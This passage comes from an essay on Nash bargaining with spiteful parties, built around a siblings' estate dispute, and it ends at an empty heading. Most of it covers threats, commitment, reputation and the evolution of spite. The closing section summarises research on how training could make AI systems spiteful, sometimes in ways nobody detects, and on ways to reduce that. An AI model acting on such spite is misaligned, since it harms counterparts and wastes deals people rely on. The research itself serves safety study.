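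In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), Abreu and Pearce develop Nash's suggestion for choosing among the equilibria of his 1953 game and extend it to repeated games with contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these repeated games than in Nash's original one-shot game.

### Adding spite

All these models can be solved in money alone, and spite takes only a little more algebra. Spite raises a party's break-even share by a fraction of the surplus, s1/(1 + s1) for party 1 and s2/(1 + s2) for party 2. Let k be the difference between these fractions:

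k = s1/(1 + s1) − s2/(1 + s2)

The Nash split for spiteful parties then becomes

x1 = 50 + (d1 − d2)/2 + kD/2

If the siblings are equally spiteful, k is zero. If party 1 has a spite weight of 0.5 and party 2 is selfish, k is 1/3.

A threat by party 1 raises d1 − d2 by h − c, as before. It also raises the surplus D by h + c, because everything it would destroy in a breakdown is something an agreement saves. Party 1's share therefore changes by

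(h − c)/2 + k(h + c)/2 = [(1 + k)h − (1 − k)c]/2

Spite adds k(h + c)/2 to party 1's share, an amount that increases with both the harm and the cost of the threat. Each unit of cost still lowers party 1's share overall, but by less than half a unit, because a more spiteful party gets more of any increase in the surplus.

The threat pays if c/h is less than (1 + k)/(1 − k). When party 2 is selfish, k is s1/(1 + s1), so 1 + k is (1 + 2·s1)/(1 + s1) and 1 − k is 1/(1 + s1). The condition becomes

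c/h < 1 + 2·s1

With a spite weight of 0.5, party 1 can profit from threats that, if carried out, would hurt it up to twice as much as they would hurt its sibling. With a weight of 2, the limit rises to five times as much.

For a threat by party 2, the sign of k changes, and the condition is

c/h < 1/(1 + 2·s1)

where c is now the cost to party 2 and h the harm to party 1. A selfish party that faces a sibling with a spite weight of 0.5 gains only from threats that do more than twice as much harm as they cost. Its threats enlarge the surplus too, and that helps the spiteful party.

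For a threat that does harm of 20, the changes in the threatening party's share are:

| Cost of the threat | Both selfish | Party 1 (s1 = 0.5) threatens selfish party 2 | Selfish party 2 threatens party 1 (s1 = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +6 | +10.7 | +1.3 |
| 12 | +4 | +9.3 | −1.3 |
| 20 | 0 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| 30 | −5 | +3.3 | −13.3 |
| 40 | −10 | 0 | −20 |

When carrying out a threat would cost party 1 as much as it harms party 2, the threat achieves nothing if both parties are selfish, but a spiteful party 1 still gains 6.7. Even at a cost of 30, when carrying out the threat would mean losing its 20 from the lawsuit and paying another 10, the spiteful party 1 gets a better deal if it commits to the threat than if it doesn't.

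The threats still have a determinate value when the parties are spiteful, because party 1 wants to maximize (1 − k)d1 − (1 + k)d2, party 2 wants to minimize it, and the minmax theorem applies as before. The CoCo method also gives this result if each party's utility is first divided by 1 plus its spite weight, so that a transfer of money between them raises one utility by exactly as much as it lowers the other.

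Spite changes how each party weighs the other's losses against its own when choosing a threat. When both parties are selfish, each counts the other's losses as much as its own. If party 1 has a spite weight of 0.5, it counts the other party's losses twice as much as its own, while the other party counts party 1's losses only half as much as its own. One party's spite therefore makes the other choose milder threats, even though the other's feelings haven't changed.

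Spite changes how much a threat earns even when carrying it out costs nothing. In Diffractor's example, a selfish party earned $500 by threatening a selfish victim with $1,000 of harm. A party with a spite weight of 0.5 earns $667 if its victim is selfish and $500 if its victim is equally spiteful. A selfish party earns only $333 if its victim has a spite weight of 0.5. Even a very spiteful party earns less than $1,000, so spite can at most double what a free threat earns against a selfish victim.

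### The siblings under commitment

Party 1, with its spite weight of 0.5, now commits to the second suit. The disagreement point is (12, 0) and the surplus is 88. Party 1's break-even share is 12 + 88/3, or about 41.3, party 2's is 0, and party 1 gets half of 141.3, or about 70.7. Party 2 is left with 29.3. The four possible cases are:

| Party 1's share | No second suit | Commitment to the second suit |
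|---|---|---|
| Selfish party 1 | 50 | 56 |
| Party 1 with s1 = 0.5 | 60 | 70.7 |

Spite and the threat together raise party 1's share by 20.7. The break-even effect accounts for 10 of this, since party 1 would get 60 without making a threat. The threat adds the other 10.7. A selfish party would have gained 6 from the same threat, and the remaining 4.7 comes from combining spite with the threat. This last amount is k(h + c)/2, or a sixth of the 28 that the second suit would destroy.

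Party 1 would lose 10.7 if it could no longer bring the second suit, and 14.7 if it kept the suit but lost its spite. These losses add up to more than 20.7 because each includes the combined part of 4.7.

Abreu and Pearce's waiting contest also supports this split, if the estate is again an income of 100 a year. When party 1 insists on 70.7, party 2 loses 29.3 a year by waiting instead of accepting. Party 1 loses the difference between party 2's offer and party 1's break-even share of 41.3. If party 2 insists on 40 and offers 60, for example, party 1 loses only 18.7 a year by waiting. Waiting costs party 2 more than it costs party 1 whenever party 2 demands more than 29.3.

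Party 2 could answer with a second suit of its own, which would also cost 8 and do 20 in harm. This would restore the 50:50 split against a selfish sibling, but it wins back only 1.3 against the spiteful one, and party 1 still gets 69.3. That is 9.3 more than if neither could sue a second time, although each can now do the other equal damage.

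## When a threat would be carried out

The second suit raised a selfish party 1's share from 50 to 56 only because party 1 had signed a contract with its lawyer and could not cancel it. Without that contract, party 1 would decide again after the talks failed, when filing the suit would cost it 8 and could no longer get it a better deal. A selfish party 1 would not file, and a sibling who expects this has no reason to concede more than 50.

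*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on how distant agents might cooperate without contact, raises the general objection that Nash's threats require parties to commit to actions they would not choose when the time came, which people often can't do. Spite removes part of this difficulty, because a spiteful party may want to carry out its threat anyway.

### Which threats are credible

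If party 1 does nothing more after the talks fail, its utility is d1 − s1·d2. If it carries out its threat, its utility is (d1 − c) − s1(d2 − h), which differs by s1·h − c. It therefore carries out the threat if

s1·h > c

or, equivalently, if c/h is less than s1. A selfish party never meets this condition unless the harm costs it nothing. With a spite weight of 0.5, party 1 will pay up to 10 to do harm of 20.

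*Game theory exercises*, a set of problems in behavioural economics, contains a similar example. A customer, Hayley, gets a payoff of −5 if she sues a salesman and −1 if she lets the matter drop, so her threat to sue is empty. If suing would also give her satisfaction worth 6, her payoff from suing rises to 1 and the threat becomes credible.

Wanting to carry out a threat is a stricter test than profiting from a commitment to it. Against a selfish opponent, a commitment pays whenever c/h is below 1 + 2·s1. Together, the two limits divide party 1's possible threats into three bands:

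| Cost relative to harm | With s1 = 0.5 and harm of 20 | What the threat does for party 1 |
|---|---|---|
| c/h below s1 | Cost below 10 | Improves its share without any commitment |
| c/h between s1 and 1 + 2·s1 | Cost between 10 and 40 | Improves its share only with commitment |
| c/h above 1 + 2·s1 | Cost above 40 | Lowers its share if it commits, so it is pointless |

For a selfish party the limits are 0 and 1, so every costly threat that could help it needs commitment. Spite raises both limits, but however large s1 becomes, the credible band covers less than half of the range in which threats are profitable. Threats in the rest of that range still need commitment.

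Against a selfish opponent, party 1 never wants to carry out a threat that weakens its own bargaining position, because s1 is smaller than the upper limit of 1 + 2·s1. If party 2 is spiteful too, the upper limit falls to (1 + 2·s1 + s1·s2)/(1 + 2·s2 + s1·s2). That limit still exceeds s1 as long as s1·s2 is below 1, which is also the condition for any deal to be possible.

Contrary to a common view, Slantchev (2014) argues in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that a credible threat need not hurt the target more than it hurts the party making it. In the siblings example, the second suit would do 20 in harm at a cost of 8, yet a selfish party 1 would not file it. A party with a spite weight of 2 would pay 30 to do the same harm. Two selfish parties can compare the harm with the cost to see whether a commitment would be worth making, but not whether anyone would carry out the threat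 without one.

A party whose threat isn't credible can try to bind itself. Slantchev lists three ways to do this: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), a party can commit because it would lose something by backing down, and that loss depends on what the parties have demanded.

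Commitment can be useful even to a party that has a credible threat. Suppose party 1, with its spite weight of 0.5, could choose between the original suit over the house and a more aggressive version that costs 14 and does 30 in harm. Committing to the aggressive suit would add 15.3 to party 1's share, compared with 10.7 for the original. But once talks had failed, the aggressive suit would be worth 0.5 × 30 − 14 = 1 to party 1, and the original would be worth 0.5 × 20 − 8 = 2. Either suit would be credible if it were the only option. If both are available and party 1 has not committed to one, party 2 will expect the original suit.

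### The siblings without commitment

If only the original suit is available, the disagreement point for a selfish party 1 stays at (20, 20), and its share falls back to 50. A spiteful party 1 would still sue, because it gains 10 in satisfaction from its sibling's loss of 20, which is more than the 8 it pays. The disagreement point is therefore still (12, 0), and party 1 keeps about 70.7.

| Party 1's share | No second suit | Second suit with commitment | Second suit without commitment |
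|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish party 1 | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| Party 1 with s1 = 0.5 | 60 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

Party 1 gains 14.7 from being spiteful when both selfish and spiteful parties can commit, and 20.7 when neither can. This is one reason a party might adopt spite as a substitute for commitment. A court that refused to enforce the contract with the lawyer would protect party 2 from a selfish sibling but not from this spiteful one.

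When both siblings could commit, party 2 could respond by threatening a second suit, which reduced party 1's share from 70.7 to 69.3. Without commitment, party 2 also loses this threat, because a selfish party 2 would never file the suit, and party 1's share returns to 70.7.

These results depend on whether party 1's threat to sue is credible, which it becomes at a spite weight of 8/20 = 0.4. Just below that weight party 1 gets about 58.6, and just above it about 68.6. At 0.4, party 1 is indifferent between suing and not suing, so its own break-even share is the same either way. Party 2's break-even share is 20 lower if party 1 would sue, and half of that goes to party 1. A tiny increase in spite can therefore bring party 1 a gain of 10 units, whereas with a fixed disagreement point a small increase always brought only a little more money.

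### The deal must also be enforceable

The second suit is worth 2 to the spiteful party 1 whether talks fail or succeed. Party 1 could sign the deal, collect its 70.7 and then sue over the house anyway, leaving itself with 62.7 and its sibling with 9.3. The same inequality that makes its threat to sue credible, s1·h > c, also means that its promise not to sue isn't credible. By contrast, a selfish party needs help to make its threat credible, but it has no reason to sue once it has been paid.

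If nothing can stop party 1 from suing, party 2 has no reason to pay to avoid the suit. Both siblings know that the suit will take 8 from party 1 and 20 from party 2 whether or not they settle, so it doesn't affect their bargaining. They divide the estate 60:40, as they would if party 1 had no claim to the house. Party 1 then sues, which leaves them with 52 and 20.

Party 1 is also worse off. Its utility is 52 − 10 = 42, whereas an enforceable deal at 70.7 would have given it 56. Party 2 would have had 29.3 instead of 20 under that deal. Both siblings therefore want party 1 to be able to give up its right to sue.

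For a lawsuit, a signed release of the claim might be enough, but other kinds of harm are harder to sign away. If party 1 could do the same damage at the same cost by spreading rumours, the contract would have to include a penalty. Each unit that party 1 pays party 2 lowers party 1's utility by 1.5, so a penalty of just over 1.3 would cancel the 2 it gains from the harm. That assumes party 2 can always prove who was responsible. If it can prove this only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 13.3.

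Paying in instalments doesn't solve the problem by itself. After the last payment, party 1 would have no further payments to lose and would do the harm. Party 2 would foresee this and withhold the last payment, and the same reasoning applies to the one before it.

A vengeful party could be easier to settle with than a constantly spiteful one. If party 1 wanted to hurt its sibling only for refusing a reasonable offer, it would no longer want to once they had agreed. Its threat to do harm after a refusal and its promise not to after an agreement could then both be credible. Constant spite lacks this advantage because it doesn't depend on what the sibling has done.

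### Other sources of a threat's force

Theorists who dropped Nash's binding threats have mostly kept his binding agreements. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) recast his model as a series of alternating offers in which talks may break down for good. In their version with commitment, a threat works because the party cannot back out, as in Nash's model, while in the version without commitment, it works only if the party would choose to carry it out when the time came.

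Both versions give different results from the standard models. Houba and Bolt can recover the original results by adding assumptions, and they infer that the standard analysis makes these assumptions implicitly. The figures of 56 and 70.7 therefore depend on Nash's two-stage model, and a different bargaining procedure could change them.

Other models let the parties do harm while they are still bargaining. Avery and Zemsky (1994) study one form, "money burning", in *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining*. Manzini, in *Strategic Bargaining with Destructive Power*, describes it as imposing a cost on the other side for refusing an offer while leaving the pie intact. The threat's credibility depends on what both sides expect to happen next. A party will burn money after a refusal if doing so leads to a better offer in the next round and not doing so leads to a worse one. But the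 parties could just as consistently expect burning to achieve nothing, in which case nobody would do it, so such models have several equilibria.

Credibility also depends on when the harm is done. Manzini notes, citing Avery and Zemsky among others, that a party can credibly do harm after the other side refuses its offer, but not after refusing an offer itself, when it is about to make its own. The reward for doing harm has to come from the other side's next offer.

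Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, show how such rewards work. Two selfish players divide a surplus of 1 per period. After each refusal, they play a separate game that determines their payoffs for that period. In one example, each gets nothing if both do what is best for themselves, but player 1 can give player 2 a payoff of 0.6 by sacrificing 0.2.

In one equilibrium, player 1 makes this sacrifice whenever player 2 refuses an offer, because player 2's next offer makes up for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra share of about 0.022 in every later period is enough. Player 2 offers this extra share because the talks would otherwise revert to Rubinstein's division, which leaves it worse off. In this equilibrium, player 2 loses so little by refusing offers that player 1's share as first proposer falls from about 0.53 to 0.32.

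Player 1's costly action helps player 2 in this example, but similar rewards can also support costly harm. *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (Houba and Wen, 2007) shows that, in a more general model with sufficiently patient players, there is an equilibrium in which a player who refuses an offer gets only the lowest payoff the other player can force on them in that period.

Compensating a player for a sacrifice isn't always worthwhile. In another of Busch and Wen's examples, the sacrifice lowers player 1's payoff by as much as 1.1 and raises player 2's by only 0.9. Player 2 would lose by compensating player 1, so player 1 doesn't make the sacrifice, and the only equilibrium is immediate agreement on Rubinstein's terms.

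In Manzini's own model, a union can permanently destroy part of a firm's profits each time the firm refuses its offer. If it destroys a tenth of what remains each time and the discount factor is 0.9, its share as first proposer rises from about 0.53 to 0.70. Each act of destruction is credible only if it is no larger than the discounted total of later ones. The union keeps destroying profits because, if it ever failed to do so, the talks would revert to an ordinary division of whatever was left.

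Threatening a fixed number of destructive acts would not work. The union would gain nothing from the last act, so the firm would not expect the union to carry it out. The act before it would then be pointless too, and so on back to the first. A sufficiently spiteful union could avoid this problem, because it might want to carry out the last act for its own sake.

In *Bargaining and Destructive Power* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2007), each party destroys some of the possible agreements on its turn and then makes an offer. For example, workers might neglect the firm's machinery, which removes the outcomes management likes best. A party can destroy outcomes that only the other side wanted, so it needn't hurt itself. Neither party has to promise to do anything if talks fail, and they agree in the first round. If they are dividing money and have equal power to destroy, they get equal shares.

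In Abreu and Pearce's waiting contest, reputation gives a selfish party a reason to carry out its threat. A selfish party 1 that does damage while it waits could save 8 a year by stopping, but stopping would reveal that it isn't one of the stubborn types it has been imitating. Abreu and Pearce prove that, when the stubborn types have fixed demands and actions, being the first to reveal this is equivalent to accepting the other side's offer. Party 1 therefore keeps doing damage to preserve its chance of getting the deal it wants.

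Stubborn types may have to be extremely rare before party 1 can expect to get nearly 56. Suppose party 1 insists on 56 and party 2 on 50. If each has a 1% chance of being truly stubborn once it has made its demand, Abreu and Pearce's formula implies that party 2 gives in at the start with a probability of about 47%. If the chance of being stubborn is one in a million, that probability rises only to about 85%. A party 1 with a spite weight of 0.5 would keep up this damage even with no reputation to protect, because it enjoys its sibling's yearly loss of 20 more than it minds its own loss of 8.

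### Repetition and reputation across disputes

A selfish party may also carry out a threat to protect its reputation in later disputes. Suppose party 1 divides an estate like this one every year, each time with a different relative who knows how the earlier disputes went. As long as party 1 has always sued when talks failed, each relative expects it to sue again and settles for 44. If party 1 once fails to sue, later relatives stop believing the threat and insist on 50.

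When a relative refuses to settle, suing costs party 1 an extra 8 that year but preserves a gain of 6 in every later year. With a yearly discount factor of δ, it will sue if

6·δ/(1 − δ) > 8

which requires δ to be above about 0.57. Party 1 doesn't have to care about its relatives' losses at all. Spite is therefore sufficient to make some harmful threats credible, but it isn't necessary.

Spite and repetition also reinforce each other. If the suit cost 12 instead of 8, even a party with a spite weight of 0.5 would not file it in a single dispute. In the repeated version, it would file with any discount factor above 0.125, while a selfish party would need one above 0.75. The spiteful party loses only 2 in utility by suing, because it enjoys the harm to its opponent, and it has more to gain from future settlements.

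Repetition alone doesn't guarantee that the threat works. If the relatives believe from the start that party 1 will never sue, party 1 has no reputation to protect. The threat would also unravel, as Manzini describes, if everyone knew which dispute would be the last.

A small chance that party 1 is a stubborn type can overcome both problems. Abreu and Pearce recount Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 result about a patient party facing a series of opponents who each play once. If there is any chance that the party is a type that always carries out its best commitment, it can get nearly as much as it would if it could commit.

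Reputation works less reliably when the same two long-lived parties keep meeting. According to Abreu and Pearce, one party may be afraid to give in because the other might be a vindictive type that will punish it anyway. Binding contracts remove that fear, because a party that accepts one knows exactly what it will get. The fear is justified when the other party really is spiteful, since giving in without such a contract would not stop the harm.

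Selfish parties can have these reasons to do damage, so destruction is poor evidence of spite. Bush, Shi and Wen (1998), in *Bargaining with Surplus Destruction*, find equilibria in which a player destroys part of the surplus even though neither side has any private information. An outsider could easily mistake this for malice. Harm done in secret, or after the last dispute, is better evidence of spite because it can't help a selfish party get a better deal.

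## How parties come to have, appoint or feign spite

Without a binding contract, party 1 gets 50 if it is selfish and about 70.7 if it has a spite weight of 0.5. A selfish party 1 would therefore gain about 21 units if it could make itself that spiteful toward its sibling before the talks began. If it can't, it might appoint a spiteful negotiator or pretend to be spiteful itself.

### Feelings as commitments

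Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) includes tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch each other and act with the expectations they create in mind. A feeling can help a party in such bargaining if the other side sees it and knows what it will lead to. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces back to Schelling the idea that a party can gain by pursuing something other than its own payoff.

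Jack Hirshleifer applied the idea to emotions in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). An angry person needs no contract with a lawyer, because anger supplies the motive to carry out the threat. His *The Affections and the Passions* (1993) distinguishes stable goodwill or ill will towards a particular person (the affections) from reactions to what that person does (the passions). A constant spite weight is therefore an affection, while vengefulness is a passion. Either can make a selfish opponent cooperate, but to survive in competition with selfish players, the emotional party has to gain materially as well as feel better. Party 1 meets this condition if its sibling settles for 29.3, but not if the talks fail and it is left with 12 and the satisfaction of its spite.

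Anger may also depend on what the parties have said. *Credible Threats* (2025) sets out a theory in which stating a threat affects behaviour through beliefs and emotions, even where standard analyses predict no effect. A constant spite weight leaves this out, since party 1's decision to sue would not depend on what it had announced.

### When selection favours spite

Economists have asked whether spite raises people's material payoffs enough to spread. In their models, people act rationally on whatever preferences they have, and the preferences that bring the highest material payoffs become more common through inheritance or imitation.

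DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, review a much-used example. Two players choose actions a1 and a2, and player 1 receives

a1(κ·a2 + m − a1)

where m is a positive constant and κ measures how much each player's action helps or harms the other. Each player maximises its own payoff plus α times the other's, and each knows the other's α. Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, showed that only one value is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare newcomers with a different α cannot displace it:

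α = κ/(2 − κ)

A positive κ therefore produces altruism and a negative κ produces spite. With κ = −1 and m = 12, the players are like two firms selling the same product, where each unit that either firm sells lowers the price for both. The stable spite weight is 1/3, and the profits are:

| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 16 | 16 |
| Spiteful | Selfish | 17.3 | 13.0 |
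| Spiteful | Spiteful | 13.5 | 13.5 |

Two selfish firms produce 4 units each. If firm 1 is spiteful, it produces 4.8, and it gains because a selfish firm 2 expects this and cuts its output to 3.6. But firm 2 can raise its profit from 13.0 to 13.5 by being spiteful too, so both firms become spiteful and earn less than two selfish firms would. When κ is 0.5, by contrast, the stable weight is altruistic, at 1/3, and each player's payoff rises from 64 to 67.5.

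Heifetz and his co-authors explain why some bias usually benefits a player. A slight bias moves the player only a little away from the best action, which barely lowers their payoff directly, but the opponent's response to the bias can change that payoff considerably. *What to maximize if you must* (2007) extends this to almost every game and almost every kind of bias.

Which bias evolves depends on three things: whether the opponent's action helps or hurts, whether the bias makes a player do more or less, and whether doing more encourages the opponent to do more or less. When the bias is a weight on the other's payoff, the first two always offset each other, because an altruist does more of what helps and less of what hurts. Only the opponent's response then matters. Altruism evolves if one player doing more encourages the other to do more (*strategic complements*), and spite evolves if it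 encourages the other to do less (*strategic substitutes*). Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable*, had already found that the success of altruism depends on this distinction. The general condition assumes a symmetric game with a single equilibrium and preferences that both players can see.

The siblings' bargain has no such moderate equilibrium. If party 2 has a spite weight of 0.5, party 1's share rises from 40 when it is selfish to almost 60 as its own spite weight approaches 2. At higher weights no deal is possible and party 1 gets 20. Each party therefore does best with a spite weight just below the level that would prevent a deal. As in Nash's demand game, many different outcomes are then nearly stable, and a slight misjudgement loses the siblings 60.

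*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) finds that toughness can survive in a two-stage demand game even if it wastes almost the whole surplus. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) identifies a class of bargaining procedures under which a population settles on moderate toughness.

All of this depends on what the other side can see. If firm 2 can't tell that its rival is spiteful, it goes on producing 4 units. The spiteful firm then produces 4.67 and earns 15.6, less than the 16 it would earn by being selfish. *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov, 1999) finds that only selfishness is stable when preferences are private. In the ultimatum game, too, selection eliminates tough responders unless the proposer can see that they are committed to rejecting low offers. But *What to maximize if you must*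 shows that selfishness need not win when players observe preferences imperfectly.

These models also leave out the option of simply committing to an action. A firm that always produced 4.5 would do as well against a spiteful rival as a spiteful firm does, without being spiteful itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that once such fixed strategies are available, spite is no longer the only stable outcome. If players are penalized for thinking, a single game favors the simplest strategy, which is always to produce the selfish 4. But players who face many different games would need a separate rule for each. When the penalty for keeping separate rules is high enough, the simulated populations return to altruism or spite, since one disposition can guide play in every game. This seems a better argument for expecting spite in people than any single game provides.

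### Appointing someone else

A party that can't change its own feelings can still choose who negotiates for it. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, models two nations bargaining over a good that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions. Each nation has one unit of resources, contributes a share x to the public good and spends the rest on a private good such as health care. A citizen of nation 1 has the utility

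θ·ln(1 − x1) + x1 + x2

where θ is that citizen's taste for the private good. A citizen who could set the nation's contribution alone would choose 1 − θ.

In each nation a principal, roughly the decisive voter, can pick any citizen to negotiate as her agent. The agents then reach the Nash solution for their own utilities. Under *weak delegation*, the principals take over if talks fail, and each contributes what she thinks best. Under *strong delegation*, each agent decides what his nation contributes if talks fail, and his principal cannot overrule him.

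For two identical principals with θ = 0.2, Segendorff's example gives:

| Arrangement | Agents' θ | Each nation's contribution | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals negotiate themselves | – | 0.90 | 1.3395 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.3268 |
| No negotiation | – | 0.80 | 1.2781 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.2227 |

Under weak delegation, each nation contributes 0.8 if negotiations fail, whoever the agents are. An agent with a higher θ is useful only because he is more averse to contributing and so holds out for better terms. His effect is like that of spite with a fixed disagreement point. Weak delegation can't leave a principal worse off than no negotiation would, because she could always represent herself and get at least that much.

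Strong delegation adds a threat. If talks fail, an agent with θ = 0.5 would contribute only 0.5, where his principal would have contributed 0.8. This makes failure worse for the other nation's agent, who concedes more. Each principal therefore wants such an agent, but when both appoint one, neither gains an advantage, and both agents undervalue the public good. They agree to contribute 0.75 each, which is efficient for the agents but provides less of the public good than the principals would have provided without talks. The four arrangements rank the same when the principals differ, with θ at 0.3 and 0.2.

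These agents would cut their contributions out of indifference to the public good rather than spite, but the cuts would harm the other nation just as much.

The siblings could use the same tactic. Suppose a selfish party 1 hires a lawyer who wants money for the client and dislikes party 2 with a weight of 0.5. If party 1 keeps control of what happens when talks fail, the lawyer wins party 1 60. If the lawyer also decides whether to bring the second suit, party 1 gets 70.7. When both siblings hire such lawyers with full authority, each gets 50 again. Unlike Segendorff's principals, they lose nothing as long as the talks succeed, because the lawyers' tastes affect how the estate is split, not its size. If the talks failed, however, both second suits would now follow as well.

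In a second essay, Segendorff lets each principal choose how much authority to give an agent. Each chooses strong delegation and hands over all of it, because an agent's indifference to the public good is a threat only to the extent that he can act on it. Even if the principals fix the agents' authority before picking them, they still pick people who care less about the public good than the principals do. Two principals who would both prefer weak delegation therefore need a joint rule, since neither will give up the threat alone.

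The threat also works only if the principal can't take back control. In Segendorff's example, a population knows that resisting a president's decision would set off a damaging political crisis. Likewise, party 1's lawyer is a threat only if party 1 can't dismiss the lawyer when talks fail.

### Pretending

Faking spite is cheaper than hiring a spiteful agent. In *Emotions*, Collins quotes Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", a plan to persuade the North Vietnamese that Nixon might do anything to stop the war and that nobody could restrain him. Feigned anger can work, at least on people who don't suspect it. Jang and Bottom note in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* that scripted angry messages have increased concessions in a series of recent experiments.

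Anyone can claim to be spiteful. If party 2 would concede 60 to a sibling who claims a spite weight of 0.5, a selfish party 1 will claim that weight too. Party 2 can't observe its sibling's motives, and past quarrels may reflect only a selfish party's effort to build a reputation for spite.

*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) analyses a related problem, in which each party privately knows what it would get if talks failed, and both know that some agreement would be better for both. Suppose they are dividing something like money, and every combination of their possible disagreement payoffs has some chance of occurring. Then under any procedure that always ends in an efficient agreement and gives neither party a reason to lie, each party's expected share cannot depend on its disagreement payoff.

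If a procedure always ends in agreement, a party's expected share can't depend on its true disagreement payoff. When the two parties' payoffs are statistically independent, this is because a party that could get a larger share by reporting a different payoff would report it. The result also holds when one party's payoff is evidence about the other's, even though the procedure could then compare their reports to catch liars. The shares always add up to the same total, so choosing what to report is a strictly competitive game. Each party can guarantee itself the value of that game and can't expect more.

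Van Damme and Lang's result extends to spite, though they do not discuss it. If party 1 has a private spite weight s1, it behaves exactly like a selfish party with a private disagreement payoff of b1, because its utility gain from a share x1 is (1 + s1)(x1 − b1) and the factor 1 + s1 does not affect its choices. The theorem then applies as long as even the most spiteful pair of parties could reach a deal, which requires s1·s2 to be below 1.

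For example, party 1 might be selfish or have a spite weight of 0.5, and only party 1 knows which. A procedure that always produces a settlement has to give both types the same expected share, somewhere between 40 and 80, so an arbitrator who wants to be sure of a settlement can't reward only genuine spite. If the share is 50, party 1 gains nothing from being spiteful, and if it is 60, a selfish party 1 gets the same reward as a spiteful one.

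Only a risk of failure can separate a spiteful party from a selfish one. Suppose party 1 can either take 50 for certain or claim 60 with a one-in-four chance of ending in the lawsuit. A selfish party 1 gains nothing from the gamble, since three quarters of 60 plus a quarter of 20 is 50. A spiteful party 1 values the lawsuit as much as a share of 40, so the gamble is worth 55 to it. It can therefore prove that its spite is genuine, but only by going to court a quarter of the time.

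Van Damme and Lang doubt that rational parties would stick to such a scheme. Once it required them to end without agreement, both would prefer to renegotiate. A selfish party 1 that expected renegotiation would have a reason to fake spite again.

Insisting on fairness makes disagreement more likely. If every type of each party must expect the same gain over disagreement, a party 1 whose break-even share is one unit higher must expect a payoff one unit higher. The types differ only in how they value disagreement, so disagreement must be almost certain to produce that difference. Van Damme and Lang prove that when the private payoffs are independent, a procedure that meets this requirement ends in disagreement except possibly when both parties have their lowest possible payoffs.

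### How doubt leads to lawsuits

Ordinary bargaining can also fail when one party doesn't know how spiteful the other is. Suppose party 2 makes a final offer without knowing whether party 1, its sibling, is selfish or has a spite weight of 0.5. Party 1 can bring the second suit but has not committed to doing so. A selfish party 1 would accept anything above 20, while a spiteful one would need at least 41.3.

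Party 2 can offer 41.3 and be sure of keeping 58.7. Or it can offer just over 20, which leaves it with almost 80 if its sibling is selfish and with nothing if its sibling is spiteful and brings both suits. If q is the probability that party 1 is spiteful, the low offer is better on average when

80(1 − q) > 58.7

which means when q is below about 0.27. A party 2 that thinks spite fairly unlikely will therefore take the risk, and every party 1 that really is spiteful will refuse and sue. Party 1 is left with 12, compared with the 50 that a selfish party gets when nobody doubts its motives.

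Spiteful people are rarer than that in the surveys that Fehr and Charness review, so a low offer would often be the better choice against a stranger. Party 1's claim to be spiteful wouldn't change this if selfish siblings make the same claim. The possibility of a second suit makes party 2 a little more careful, since without it the low offer would be the better choice for any q below a third. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) describes the same trade-off in international relations, where "irrational" toughness brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict.

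### Spite from AI training

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training could make an AI system spiteful without anyone intending it. One is the commitment effect. If spite makes other agents give in to an AI's demands, training that rewards the results will tend to favour spite, particularly in games such as Chicken, where a player gains less from being bold when the other player is bold.

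Selection between agents could also favor spite directly. If developers keep whichever of two agents scores higher, lowering the rival's score by a point is as useful as gaining one. An agent that learned to value the two equally would have a spite weight of 1, and two such agents could never find a deal that both preferred to failure.

An AI could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate at their own expense. Macé and colleagues add that human negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, which could also push an AI that learns from them toward spite.

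Their last route to spite is a failure to generalise correctly. For instance, agents that train together might learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. If no agent betrays another during training, they never carry out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. The agents might then apply it where a milder response would do.

Of these routes, only the commitment effect requires other agents to detect the spite. The rest could produce spite that nobody knows about. In a negotiation, this is worse than spite that others know about, because it wins no concessions and still makes the AI refuse offers that others thought it would accept.

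Macé and colleagues propose reducing these pressures by selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance, replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering spiteful examples out of the training data. But competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. In the siblings' case, losing a spite weight of 0.5 leaves party 1 worse off by between 10 and 20.7, depending on whether it can bring the second suit and commit to bringing it.

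Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because other agents may know little about what shaped the AI's preferences or may have fixed their own strategies beforehand. The first reason would be weaker if AI systems could inspect each other's training or code. The researchers also think the changes would matter most if developers had already failed to give the AI the goals they intended, in which case a worse deal for that AI is less of a loss to people. Overall, they judge reducing spite moderately more likely to help than harm.

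They still want AIs to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, so developers would need to distinguish a spiteful AI from one that punishes to deter. In 2023 they listed tests for this among the unsolved problems.

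## What bargaining experiments show

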